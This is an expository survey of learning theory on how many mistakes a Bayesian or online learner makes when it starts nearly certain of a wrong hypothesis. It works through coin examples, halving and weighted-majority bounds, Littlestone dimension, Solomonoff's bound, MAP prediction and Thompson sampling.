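# How near-certainty in a wrong hypothesis determines the number of mistakes an agent makes

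## How a credence sets the number of mistakes

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about the world and revises those probabilities as it makes observations. If it starts out nearly sure of a false hypothesis, it acts on that hypothesis and makes mistakes until the observations outweigh its initial confidence. Statisticians, learning theorists and AI safety researchers have all studied how many mistakes it makes before then. Their answers range from a handful to infinitely many, largely because they make different assumptions about what the learner observes and how harmful its mistakes are.

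The simplest case needs only a coin and two hypotheses, and a short calculation settles it.

### A learner with two hypotheses

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. A learner considers two hypotheses, the true one and a wrong one under which heads has probability 0.4. In each round the learner predicts heads or tails, sees the toss and updates. Its *credence* in a hypothesis is the probability it gives to that hypothesis. Its credences before the first toss are its *prior*, and the prior credence in the true hypothesis is the truth's *prior weight*, w. Here w is a small number ε, so the wrong hypothesis starts with credence 1−ε. If ε is about one in a million, the learner begins 99.9999% sure that the coin favours tails.

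Under Bayes' rule, each toss multiplies the ratio of the two credences by a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that toss under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{true}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{true})}$$

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War, called this the factor principle. Codebreakers had to multiply thousands of such factors, so Turing took logarithms and added them. He illustrates the method with a man who may have died of heart failure. The prior odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds). The man died in bed, which adds 4.3. His father died of heart failure, which adds 3.8, and his bedroom was on the ground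 floor, which for the sake of the example adds 10. The total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 that he died of heart failure.

The *log-odds* is the logarithm of the ratio between two credences. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 4.3 decibans. In the coin example, the log-odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis start at ln((1−ε)/ε), which is 13.8 nats for odds of a million to one. Each head subtracts ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.405 nats, and each tail adds the same amount.

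Log-odds also make very high credences easier to compare. The textbook chapter *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995) points out that hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999, but the difference between 30 and 40 decibels of evidence is clear. Credences of 0.999999 and 0.999999999999 look alike as probabilities, but they correspond to about 60 and 120 decibels, so the second is twice as far from even odds.

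### From log-odds to rounds

What remains is to find how fast the tosses wear the log-odds down. The *evidence per round*, D, is the average log-likelihood ratio, in nats, by which one observation favours the truth over the wrong hypothesis. Statisticians know it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. According to Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, Turing used the same quantity to judge in advance whether a codebreaking procedure was worth running, and remarked that it is never negative: on average, evidence cannot count against a true hypothesis. For the coin,

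$$D = 0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}+0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 0.081\text{ nats}.$$

Over many rounds the average evidence per toss settles at D, by the law of large numbers. (*Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) and *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) both carry the argument out in general.) So the log-odds fall by about D per round, and the two hypotheses draw level after roughly

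$$n\approx\frac{\ln\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)}{D}$$

rounds. Starting odds of a million to one take 13.8/0.081, or about 170 tosses. Odds of 10¹² to one take about 341. Squaring the odds doubles the count, and each further factor of ten adds only 28 tosses.

For this coin, the average number of tosses can also be calculated exactly. Heads and tails move the log-odds by equal and opposite steps, so only the lead of heads over tails matters. At a million to one, the learner changes its mind when heads lead by 35, since a lead of 34 falls just short. The lead grows by 0.2 per toss on average, so reaching 35 takes an average of 175 tosses. The earlier estimate is slightly low because it ignores the fact that evidence arrives in whole tosses.

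| Starting odds for the wrong hypothesis | Estimate, ln(odds)/D | Lead of heads needed | Exact average until the learner first switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ to 1 | 85 | 18 | 90 |
| 10⁶ to 1 | 170 | 35 | 175 |
| 10¹² to 1 | 341 | 69 | 345 |

Individual runs vary widely around these averages. Good reports another of Turing's findings, that when the accumulated evidence follows a normal distribution, its variance in nats is twice its mean. After 170 tosses the evidence averages 13.8 nats, with a standard deviation of about 5.3, or roughly 65 tosses' worth. A learner could therefore easily switch after 110 tosses or after 240. Good calls the variance "disconcertingly large" in radar, and says the same of the wartime codebreaking.

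The evidence from each observation, which is the denominator of the estimate, often matters more than the confidence. In another of Turing's examples, three intercepted messages all have the letter V in 17th place and G in 18th. Turing puts the prior probability that the cipher has such a rule at one in five million. A codebreaker who shares that guess is surer of the wrong hypothesis, that the letters are random, than the coin learner was. Yet after three messages the odds are about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. A message would show that pair by chance once in 676 times, so each one provides 6.5 nats of evidence. Overturning the same prior with the 0.6/0.4 coin would take about 190 tosses.

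Each toss can also provide far less evidence than in the coin example. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2004) shows that for two coins with biases between 1/4 and 3/4, D lies between 2 and 8/3 times the square of the gap between the biases. If the gap shrinks tenfold, leaving biases of 0.51 and 0.49, the evidence per toss falls about a hundredfold, and the learner that began at a million to one needs about 17,300 tosses. At the other extreme, if the wrong hypothesis gives heads zero probability, a single head refutes it whatever the prior odds, as long as ε is above zero.

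The coin learner could switch sooner on average only by accepting a greater risk of abandoning a true hypothesis. It drops its favoured hypothesis when the likelihood ratio against it reaches a million, so it is running a version of Wald's sequential test, a procedure from the 1940s for deciding between hypotheses while data come in. If the favoured hypothesis were true, the chance that the learner would ever drop it would be at most one in a million. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that any test which holds false alarms to a rate α, and is sure to reject a false hypothesis eventually, needs at least ln(1/α)/D observations on average to do so. A non-Bayesian rule with the same protection against false alarms would therefore also need the 170 tosses. Whether that protection is worth having depends on whether the learner had good grounds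 for odds of a million to one in the first place.

### Which of those rounds are mistakes

The number of mistakes can depend on how the learner turns credences into predictions. A *Bayes mixture* averages the hypotheses, weighted by credence, while a *MAP predictor* follows only the hypothesis with the highest credence. For this coin, both make the same predictions. The mixture's probability of heads is below one half exactly when the wrong hypothesis has more than half the credence, so both predict tails until that credence falls below one half, and heads afterwards. With many hypotheses, the choice can matter a great deal. Poland and Hutter bound the mixture's total squared error by the logarithm of 1/w, while the MAP predictor's can grow in proportion to 1/w.

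A *mistake* is a wrong prediction, or an action worse than the best available one. These two criteria give different counts here. Calling tails is the worse action in all 175 rounds before the switch, so every round counts as a mistake by the second criterion. The coin lands heads six times in ten, so about 105 of those calls are wrong predictions.

A learner that knew the truth would have predicted heads throughout and been wrong about 70 times over the same stretch. The false belief therefore causes exactly 35 extra wrong predictions in every run. Until the first switch, the learner is wrong on every head and the informed learner is wrong on every tail, so the difference between their mistakes is the number of heads minus the number of tails. The learner switches when this difference reaches 35, so extra tails delay the switch without adding to the excess.

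Just after the learner first switches to predicting heads, the two hypotheses are nearly level. The probability is two thirds that the lead of heads later falls below 35 and the learner returns to predicting tails. These returns add an average of ten rounds of predicting tails, which raises the expected excess of wrong predictions by two. The average is also ten for the learner that began at 10¹² to one, because the hypotheses are nearly level at the first switch whatever the starting odds.

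A false hypothesis leads to mistakes only where the best action under it differs from the best action under the true one. If the wrong hypothesis had given heads a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.4, the learner would have held it for about 44 rounds but still made the best call, heads, in every one.

### Full certainty, and two meanings of "unbounded"

The estimate does not apply at ε = 0. The log-odds start out infinite, no finite amount of evidence reduces them, and the learner predicts tails forever. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, concluded that a reasoner should give no possibility a probability of exactly zero unless logic rules it out. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Lindley notes that if there are finitely many possibilities and none has probability zero, data can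 eventually make the true one almost certain.

A learner that follows Bayes' rule does not gradually come to give the truth zero credence. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that finite prior log-odds stay finite after finitely many observations of finite strength. If the truth has credence zero and no observation has strictly ruled it out, the learner's prior for it was already zero.

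The claim that a nearly certain learner makes an "unbounded" number of mistakes is ambiguous, because "unbounded" can mean two very different things here.

The coin learner's expected number of mistakes is finite for any credence below 1, but it grows without limit as the credence approaches 1. The number rises very slowly as the starting odds on the wrong hypothesis increase. To keep the learner wrong for a million tosses, those odds would need to be a number with about 35,000 digits.

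It can also mean that the count is infinite at a fixed credence below 1, so that a learner 99% sure of something false, or even 60% sure, never recovers. This cannot happen in the coin example, however close to 1 the credence is. The estimate gives an infinite count at a fixed ε above zero only if D is zero, for instance when the learner's own actions hide the evidence against the false hypothesis. An argument about extreme confidence shows only that the count grows slowly as confidence rises. To show that a learner with credence below 1 makes infinitely many mistakes, one has to show that the evidence stops or that the learner stops using it.

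### What the estimate takes for granted

The logarithmic estimate requires that the learner has the truth among its hypotheses, sees the feedback, uses all of it and survives its mistakes, and that the world does not change while it learns. The main views of the problem differ over these conditions. Theorists who prove mistake bounds for whole classes of hypotheses keep most of the conditions and get logarithmic counts. The exponential and infinite counts come mostly from dropping one of the conditions.

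Learning theorists call a problem *realizable* when the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Turing saw how easily this condition fails. He called his own argument about V and G "to some extent fallacious" because it allowed only two possibilities, and warned that there may always be "other theories not yet suggested". A hypothesis nobody has suggested in effect has a credence of zero, so Cromwell's rule applies to it even if nobody chose to be dogmatic. Lindley describes a scientist who models a sequence of zeros and ones as tosses of a fair coin, sees a hundred zeros in a row, and still puts the chance of a one next at 1/2, with perfectly consistent probabilities. Letting the coin's bias vary fixes this case, but the improved model still gives a probability of about 1/2 when the sequence strictly alternates, and each further repair leaves some other pattern that the model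 cannot learn.

More data do not help such a learner. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) gives the general result that credence concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, however far from it they are. Suppose the coin learner considers only 0.4 and 0.3 as the probability of heads, when the truth is still 0.6. Its log-odds for 0.4 over 0.3 rise by about 0.11 nats a round on average, so it grows more certain of 0.4 and always predicts tails.

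The coin learner sees every toss, whatever it predicted, but a learner whose actions decide what it observes gathers evidence only from the actions it takes. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, starts from an exact formula for the expected total evidence. It is a sum over actions, where each action contributes the expected number of times the learner takes it multiplied by the evidence from taking it once. An action whose results are equally likely under both hypotheses contributes nothing, however often the learner repeats it.

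Even when the evidence arrives, the learner may not give it full weight. A learner that counts each toss at half weight halves its effective D and needs 341 tosses instead of 170, which only delays the switch. If it discounts each successive toss more heavily, the evidence it counts may total less than 13.8 nats, and it may never switch.

The formula assumes that the learner survives to toss 175. If each mistaken call had a 1% chance of ending the run, the learner would reach its first switch only about one time in five.

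Agrawal and colleagues' theorems assume that observations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the coin estimate needs the same assumption. Suppose a learner starts with even odds between 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads, and the true value is 0.4. After a thousand tosses, it will have about 81 nats of evidence in favour of 0.4, and its confidence will be justified. If the probability then changes to 0.6, and the learner has no hypothesis that allows for such a change, it will need roughly another thousand tosses to return to even odds.

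## The view that the count grows only with the logarithm of the odds

A learner that is nearly certain of something false makes few mistakes before correcting itself, provided it gives the truth some credence and sees every outcome. Learning theorists have proved this in several settings, and the main proofs are short. The upper bound on mistakes is proportional to the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the truth's prior weight. The bound holds even if an adversary who knows the learner's credences picks the hardest questions. The coin learner, which gave the truth a prior weight of one in a million, needed 175 tosses because each toss was weak evidence. With the same prior weight, a learner makes at most 19 mistakes when every hypothesis makes definite predictions.

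### The halving argument

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, set out the model that most of this work uses. In each trial the learner receives an instance (a description of some case), answers 0 or 1, then finds out the right answer. A fixed function determines the right answers, and the learner has a list of candidate functions that includes it. Littlestone assumes nothing about which instances arrive or in what order, and counts mistakes in the worst case.

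Suppose the learner spreads its credence over the candidates, with w on the true one. It takes a vote among the candidates that have fitted every answer so far, weighted by credence, and predicts whatever the majority predicts. Whenever that prediction is wrong, the candidates that voted for it held at least half of the surviving weight, and the learner discards them all. The surviving weight starts at 1, so after M mistakes it is at most 2^(−M). The true function never votes for a wrong answer, so its weight w always survives. Therefore

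$$w \le 2^{-M},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad M \le \log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

Littlestone proved that when all candidates start with equal weight, the learner makes at most as many mistakes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. Blum's lecture slides, *Online learning* (2025), give the version with a prior. If the true hypothesis starts at one in a million, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, and if it starts at one in 10¹², at most 39. The bound grows this slowly because each mistake at least doubles the true hypothesis's share of the remaining credence. Blum also states the bound in terms of description length. If the true function takes 100 bits to write down and the learner sets its weight at 2^(−100), the learner makes at most 100 mistakes, even though the odds against that function started at more than 10³⁰ to one.

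How much this matters on average depends on whether the confidence was justified. Blum shows that if the prior is accurate, meaning each candidate is true as often as the learner expects, the expected number of mistakes is at most the entropy of the prior in bits. For example, suppose a learner gives 99% to one candidate and spreads the other 1% evenly over a thousand more. It makes fewer than 0.2 mistakes on average if those credences are accurate, and at most 16 when the favourite is false.

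None of this limits when the mistakes come. Littlestone points out that an adversary can repeat one easy instance any number of times before presenting instances the learner cannot yet handle. A learner can therefore be right a million times in a row and still make all 19 mistakes afterward.

### Littlestone's dimension

The halving bound is often higher than it needs to be. In Littlestone's example, each function in the class answers 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. However many such functions there are, a learner that gives them equal credence makes at most one mistake, because its first wrong answer reveals the point.

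To find the exact worst case, Littlestone drew the adversary's options as a binary tree. Each node is an instance, its two branches are the two possible answers, and every path from top to bottom has to agree with some candidate. If the deepest complete tree for the class has depth d, the adversary can follow it down and declare each of the learner's answers wrong, which forces d mistakes. The learner can also limit its mistakes to d. For each possible answer, it works out how deep a tree the candidates that give that answer allow, and it predicts the answer with the deeper tree. Whenever it is wrong, the depth falls by at least one. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, call d *Littlestone's dimension* and note that some infinite classes have a finite one.

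For cut-off points on a line, the best strategy is a binary search, and 2ⁿ possible cut-offs lead to n mistakes. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) calculates the exact dimension for intervals, which is 18 mistakes when there are 1,000 points. If the cut-off can be any real number between 0 and 1, the dimension is infinite, because the adversary can always ask about a point inside the remaining gap. This does not contradict the halving bound, because no prior can give positive weight to all of these uncountably many cut-offs.

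To keep its count small, the optimal learner may predict with functions that are not on its list of candidates. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) studies learners that must commit to a listed candidate in each round, which they may choose at random. For the worst classes, the best achievable expected count is of order d log T over T rounds, so it keeps growing slowly with time.

Littlestone's dimension takes no account of credences, but Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, show how a learner can trade mistakes under one hypothesis for mistakes under another. Suppose it wants to make at most M₁ mistakes if the first candidate is true, M₂ if the second is, and so on. It can do so whenever

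$$\sum_i 2^{-M_i} < 2.$$

If there are instances on which the candidates give every possible combination of answers, no deterministic learner can do better. With 2²⁰ candidates (about a million), a learner can guarantee no mistakes if its favourite is true and at most 20 if any other candidate is. A learner with no favourite cannot guarantee fewer than 20 either, so having a favourite does not increase the worst-case number of mistakes.

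The learner doesn't need to be nearly certain to get this guarantee. A candidate with slightly more than half the credence already wins every vote, so raising its credence to 99.9999% changes none of the learner's predictions until that candidate is ruled out.

### Why one exact hypothesis costs only one mistake

A single error refutes a hypothesis that allows no exceptions, however close to 1 its credence was, so log₂(1/w) is not the number of errors that a confident belief survives.

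For the learner with 2²⁰ candidates, the bound can be far above the actual count. Suppose the learner gives its favourite 99.9999% and divides the rest equally. Each other candidate then has a weight of about 10⁻¹², and the halving bound allows 39 mistakes. But the favourite drops out at its first error, which leaves candidates of equal weight and at most 19 more mistakes. The total is therefore at most 20, the same as for a learner that gave its favourite barely more than half.

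A learner can keep believing a hypothesis after some of its predictions fail if the hypothesis allows for noise. Suppose the wrong hypothesis predicts tails and the true one predicts heads, and both allow exceptions at the same rate. The learner then switches once heads outnumber tails by enough, as it did with the coin in the previous section, where the exception rate was 40%.

| Exceptions that both hypotheses allow | Evidence from one head, in nats | Lead of heads needed at 10⁶ to 1 | Lead needed at 10¹² to 1 | Average rounds to the first switch at 10⁶ to 1 |
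|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 7 | 13 | 9 |
| 40% | 0.405 | 35 | 69 | 175 |
| 49% | 0.040 | 346 | 691 | 17,300 |

Squaring the odds still only about doubles the required lead, but raising the rate of exceptions from 10% to 49% multiplies it by about 50. A person who is nearly certain of a theory but accepts only rare exceptions will give it up after a few failures, while someone who can blame almost any failure on bad luck may keep it for thousands of rounds.

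Errors can also continue if a new variant of the belief replaces each one that fails. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2018) gives an example in which the data are an endless run of ones, and each wrong hypothesis predicts that the ones will change to zeros in a different round. Every round without a zero refutes the variant that predicted the change in that round, but not those that predict a later change.

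Let the truth again start at one in a million. The number of mistakes now depends on how the learner divides the other 99.9999%:

- If it all goes to the variant in which the zeros start at once, the learner makes one mistake.
- If each variant in turn holds 90% of the credence that remains, the learner makes six.
- If each holds half of what remains, the learner makes 19, the most that the halving bound allows.
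- If a million hypotheses, including the truth, share the credence equally, the learner makes at most one. In each round only one variant predicts a zero, and all the others outvote it. (A MAP predictor, which follows a single hypothesis at a time, can be wrong about nearly all of them.)

Variants can thus prolong the errors, but only if they have a lot of prior weight. The vote goes wrong only if the variants that fail in that round hold at least half of the surviving credence. A thousand mistakes in a row would require the truth to start with a prior probability below one in 10³⁰¹.

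### When no hypothesis is perfect

A halving learner fails badly if even its best candidate is sometimes wrong, because it eventually discards every candidate. Littlestone and Warmuth replaced discarding with a penalty. Their learner predicts by weighted majority vote among a pool of *experts*, which may be fixed functions or prediction programs. After each of its own mistakes, it multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by a fixed factor below 1.

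With a penalty of 1/2, the proof runs much as before. At each mistake, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and the learner removes half of that, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. An expert that starts with weight w and errs m times still has at least w/2^m at the end. Since one expert cannot weigh more than the whole pool,

$$\frac{w}{2^{m}}\le\left(\frac34\right)^{M},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad M\le\frac{m+\log_2(1/w)}{\log_2(4/3)}\approx 2.41\left(m+\log_2\frac1w\right).$$

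If the best expert starts with a weight of one in a million and errs ten times, the learner makes at most 72 mistakes. If that expert is perfect, the limit is 48, compared with 19 for the halving algorithm. The limit is higher because the learner reduces the weight of experts who err instead of discarding them. Bayes' rule would also halve a wrong expert's weight relative to that of a correct one if each expert were wrong one time in three.

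The initial confidence adds at most 48 mistakes, however long the run lasts. The multiplier on m, the best expert's number of mistakes, weakens the bound more. Blum remarks that if the best expert is wrong 20% of the time, a bound of 2.4 times its mistakes is not much use, since 48% is barely better than guessing. For the coin, where even the best call is wrong 40% of the time, the same multiplier gives 96%, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

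Later work has reduced the multiplier. Geneson, Li and Tang (2025), in *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps*, trace its fall from 4.82 to 4.4035 and then to 2, in bounds that hold for any class with two possible answers. The bound with a multiplier of 2 comes from Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*. They also showed that when a learner can randomize its predictions, the best function errs m times, and the class has dimension d, the optimal expected number of mistakes is m plus a term of order √(md) + d, which gives the best function's errors a multiplier of 1.

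The result is stronger still if the errors are random rather than chosen by an adversary. Ben-David and colleagues let each reported answer be wrong with probability up to some rate below one half, and count a prediction as a mistake only if it differs from the true function's answer. For a finite class, the expected number of such mistakes stays finite over an unlimited run. With a million candidates and 25% noise, their formula gives about 103. The reported answers continue to be wrong in a quarter of rounds, so the learner's predictions eventually become far more accurate than the answers it learns from.

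### Solomonoff's bound

Votes settle which answer to give. A Bayes mixture also assigns probabilities, and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff bounded how far those can be from the true ones. Poland and Hutter state his 1978 theorem for any countable class of hypotheses that contains the truth. Write μ for the true distribution, ξ for the mixture, x₍<t₎ for the data before round t and a for a possible next outcome. Then

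$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}\sum_{a}\big(\mu(a\mid x_{<t})-\xi(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\;\le\;\ln\frac1w$$

for every n. The total expected squared error, over a run of any length, is at most ln(1/w).

The proof starts from the mixture, which contains the truth with weight w and so gives any data at least w times the probability that the truth gives them. The log-likelihood ratio between truth and mixture therefore never exceeds ln(1/w). The average of that ratio is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between truth and mixture in each round. The squared error in a round is never larger than the divergence in that round, so the total squared error is also at most ln(1/w).

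The coin learner comes close to this limit. While it is nearly certain of the wrong hypothesis, its probabilities for heads and tails are each off by 0.2, giving a squared error of 0.08 per round. Since ln(1/w) is 13.8, it could be that far off for at most about 173 rounds on average, compared with the 170 estimated from the log-odds.

When the data follow a deterministic rule, the same argument gives the halving bound again. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that, in this case, the amounts by which the mixture's probability for the actual outcome falls short of 1 add up to at most ln(1/w). The mixture's total log loss is also at most ln(1/w). With two possible outcomes, a wrong prediction means that the mixture gave the actual one a probability of at most one half, which adds at least ln 2 to the log loss. The learner can therefore make at most log₂(1/w) wrong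 predictions.

Solomonoff applied the theorem to the class of all computable hypotheses, weighting each by the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* concludes that the number of errors on a deterministic sequence is on the order of the length of its shortest program. For probabilistic data, Hutter proved in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that Solomonoff's predictor makes finitely many errors whenever a predictor that knows the true distribution does.

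Computers can only approximate Solomonoff's method. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) constructs predictors that are extremely close to the mixture on average but do very badly in particular worlds. The construction picks an opening stretch of data to which the mixture assigns a very low probability, say one in a million, and spoils the next 10,000 predictions. This adds at most 0.01 to the expected divergence under the mixture, but in a world that does begin with that stretch, the total squared error is 5,000. A learner that uses such a predictor therefore loses the protection of Solomonoff's bound in a world it was nearly certain would not occur.

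In *Stringological sequence prediction II*, Kosoy (2026) looks for narrower classes in which a predictor can be both fast and provably accurate. One of the algorithms runs in polynomial time and makes on the order of m log n mistakes on a sequence of length n, where m measures how much of the sequence does not repeat earlier parts. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) proves a bound for experts that the learner never reweights. If the learner attributes at most K errors to each expert, it makes at most 8K ln(2/w) mistakes, where w is the prior weight of the experts still in the vote at the end. Kosoy notes that deep learning predicts very well in practice but lacks rigorous mistake bounds of this kind.

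### Learners that change only after a mistake

The proofs for halving and weighted majority use only what happens in rounds where the learner is wrong. A *mistake-driven learner*, also called a conservative learner, changes its state only in those rounds. Such learners remain common. For example, all the algorithms in *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) are conservative.

Blum gives a short argument that ignoring the trials a learner gets right does not raise its worst-case mistake bound. Suppose we save the state of any deterministic learner with mistake bound M before every trial, and restore that state whenever the learner is right. The learner is then updated only on the trials it got wrong. Those trials are themselves a valid sequence of examples, and the bound covers every such sequence, so the learner still makes at most M mistakes.

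An ordinary Bayesian learner becomes surer of a hypothesis with each correct prediction from that hypothesis, whereas a mistake-driven learner changes its credences only after a wrong prediction. Suppose the coin learner starts at a million to one for the wrong hypothesis and updates only when it is wrong. Heads still lower the log-odds, but tails, which it predicts correctly, no longer raise them. It switches after 35 wrong predictions, which takes 58 tosses on average. The ordinary learner needed about 105 wrong predictions and 175 tosses.

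Forgetting its successes hurts this learner later. Once it has switched, each mistake reverses its prediction, so it ends up always predicting the result of the last toss. That is wrong 48% of the time, compared with 40% for a learner that has settled on heads. After about 375 tosses, the ordinary learner has made fewer mistakes in total, and its advantage keeps growing. The equal mistake bounds apply when some candidate fits all the data. With noise, a learner that never becomes confident remains permanently less accurate.

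Littlestone and Mesterharm (1996), in *An Apobayesian Relative of Winnow*, found the trade-off in simulations. They began with a Bayesian algorithm that classifies cases by yes-or-no attributes and whose prior assumes that only one attribute is informative. Their "apobayesian" variant is the same algorithm, but it updates only after mistakes. They ran both for 10,000 trials with 20 attributes and averaged the results over 30 runs. When one attribute was informative and matched the label 99% of the time, the Bayesian original made fewer mistakes. When five were informative and each matched 90% of the time, the variant did better. The original could not use the other informative attributes because its prior ruled out more than one. They also proved a mistake bound for the variant. The bound does not rely on that prior and requires only that some weighted sum of the attributes separates the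 two classes with a gap.

Reweighting after errors can work even when the learner never finds out whether its answers were acceptable. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), a question may have many good answers, and the learner sees one of them after each attempt. The learner then doubles the weight of every hypothesis under which its answer would have been wrong. If the demonstrations are always correct, the number of mistakes is at most the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

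### What the theorems assume

All these bounds need positive weight on the truth, or at least on something close to it. In *The Universality Lens*, Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) show that the weight of the exact truth need not matter. They bound a Bayes mixture's regret (here, its excess loss over a predictor that knows the truth) using the combined weight of all hypotheses within a small Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth. They use this to explain why very large neural networks learn well: many parameter settings produce nearly the same predictions, so the settings that produce a simple rule can have a large combined weight even under a uniform prior. The result applies to an ideal mixture, which ordinary training at best approximates. The bound is also uninformative if the hypotheses near the truth have negligible combined weight.

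The learner must also see the right answer after every prediction. Geneson and colleagues compare this with a learner that is told only whether it was right. A learner guessing a fixed four-digit passcode makes only one mistake if it sees the correct code after its first wrong guess, but it may make 9,999 if it is told only that each guess is wrong.

The answers must also be truthful. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (2025) studies feedback that may repeat the learner's own earlier hypotheses instead of the truth. With truthful feedback, a learner can find a cut-off among a million points with at most 19 mistakes. If the feedback can echo earlier hypotheses, an adversary can force on the order of a million mistakes.

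Finally, the right answer must not depend on what the learner predicts. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) considers people who change their attributes in response to the classifier that judges them. A majority vote over the surviving candidates would otherwise make at most a logarithmic number of mistakes, but in this setting it can be wrong in every round, even when the same case comes back each time.

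## The view that the count can be exponential or infinite

The logarithmic bounds apply to a learner that averages over its hypotheses and sees the right answer after every prediction. From the same starting credences, a learner that follows one hypothesis at a time can make a million mistakes where the averaging learner makes one. If the learner's own choices determine what it observes, it can keep making mistakes forever, even without being nearly certain of a wrong hypothesis.

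### Following only the leading hypothesis

For a MAP predictor, the bound on total squared error is on the order of 1/w, compared with ln(1/w) for a Bayes mixture. Poland and Hutter, who proved the larger bound, point out that MAP prediction is common. Training a neural network with a penalty on complexity, then predicting with the finished network alone, is close to MAP prediction.

The larger limit reflects errors that the predictor can actually make. In Poland and Hutter's example of an endless run of ones, each wrong hypothesis predicts a change to zeros in a different round. Here, N hypotheses, including the truth, share the credence equally. The version of the predictor they analyse looks for the best hypothesis under each possible next outcome. In every round up to N−1, one surviving hypothesis predicts a zero and others predict a one, all with the same weight. The predictor therefore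 gives each outcome a probability of one half, which adds a squared error of 1/2 per round.

The mixture's predictions also depend on how many hypotheses predict each outcome. With a million hypotheses, the mixture first assigns a probability of one in a million to a zero, and its errors over the whole run total about 1.3.

| Prior weight of the truth, w | Limit for the mixture, ln(1/w) | Mixture's total squared error in the example | MAP predictor's total squared error in the example |
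|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 1.3 | 500 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 1.3 | 500,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 1.3 | 500 billion |

The difference is just as large if we count wrong predictions. Suppose the hypotheses that predict an earlier change have very slightly more weight. A predictor that uses only the hypothesis with the most weight then always follows the one that is about to fail. At w = 10⁻⁶, it is wrong 999,999 times in a row, while the mixture is wrong once.

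The proof of the 1/w limit splits the MAP predictor's error into two parts. The first is at most ln(1/w), for the same reason as the mixture's error. The second is extra error that arises because the predictor picks a new best hypothesis for each possible outcome, so its "probabilities" can add up to more than 1. In the example they add up to 2, and scaling them to add up to 1 halves the probability of the outcome that occurs. If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to write down, the halving learner of the previous section makes at most 100 mistakes, while the limit for a MAP predictor is about 10³⁰.

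Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, show that the total can be exponentially large even without hypotheses that predict a sudden change, which may seem contrived. In their setting, every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias. The expected squared error at toss n still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the total builds up from ever smaller errors over a very long run. They also find mild conditions on the prior that bring the total down to about the mixture's level. So for a MAP predictor, how the prior divides its weight among the wrong hypotheses can matter as much as how little weight it gives the truth.

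### Acting on a hypothesis drawn at random

In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, called arms, and sees only the payoff of the arm it chose. In Thompson sampling, a popular method for such problems, the agent draws one hypothesis at random each round, with probability equal to its credence in that hypothesis, and chooses the arm that is best under it.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied how a bad prior affects Thompson sampling's regret, the expected payoff the agent loses by not always choosing the best arm. For two arms, two hypotheses and a small prior weight p on the truth, they proved upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret over T rounds, both on the order of √(T/p). Lowering p from one in a hundred to one in a million multiplies √(1/p) by 100, but only triples ln(1/p).

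In their hard case, the second arm gives a reward half the time under both hypotheses, so choosing it provides no evidence. The first arm gives a reward slightly more than half the time under the truth and slightly less under the wrong hypothesis. While the agent's credence in the truth is q, it tries the first arm in only a fraction q of rounds, so evidence arrives at q times the usual rate. An agent whose credence in the truth starts at one in a million takes a million rounds, on average, to make its first informative choice.

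The expected number of wrong choices in this case is infinite. Liu and Li's proofs use the fact that, when the data come from the true hypothesis, the average of 1/q stays the same however many observations the agent makes. Between one try of the better arm and the next, the agent makes (1−q)/q wrong choices on average. At p = 10⁻⁶, it averages 999,999 wrong choices before the first try, and the same number between the hundredth try and the hundred-and-first. Almost every run still settles on the better arm after finitely many mistakes. The average is pushed up by rare runs in which a few early tries go badly, credence in the truth falls to, say, one in a billion, and the next try then takes about a billion rounds. For the coin learner, which saw every toss, the expected count was finite at any credence below 1.

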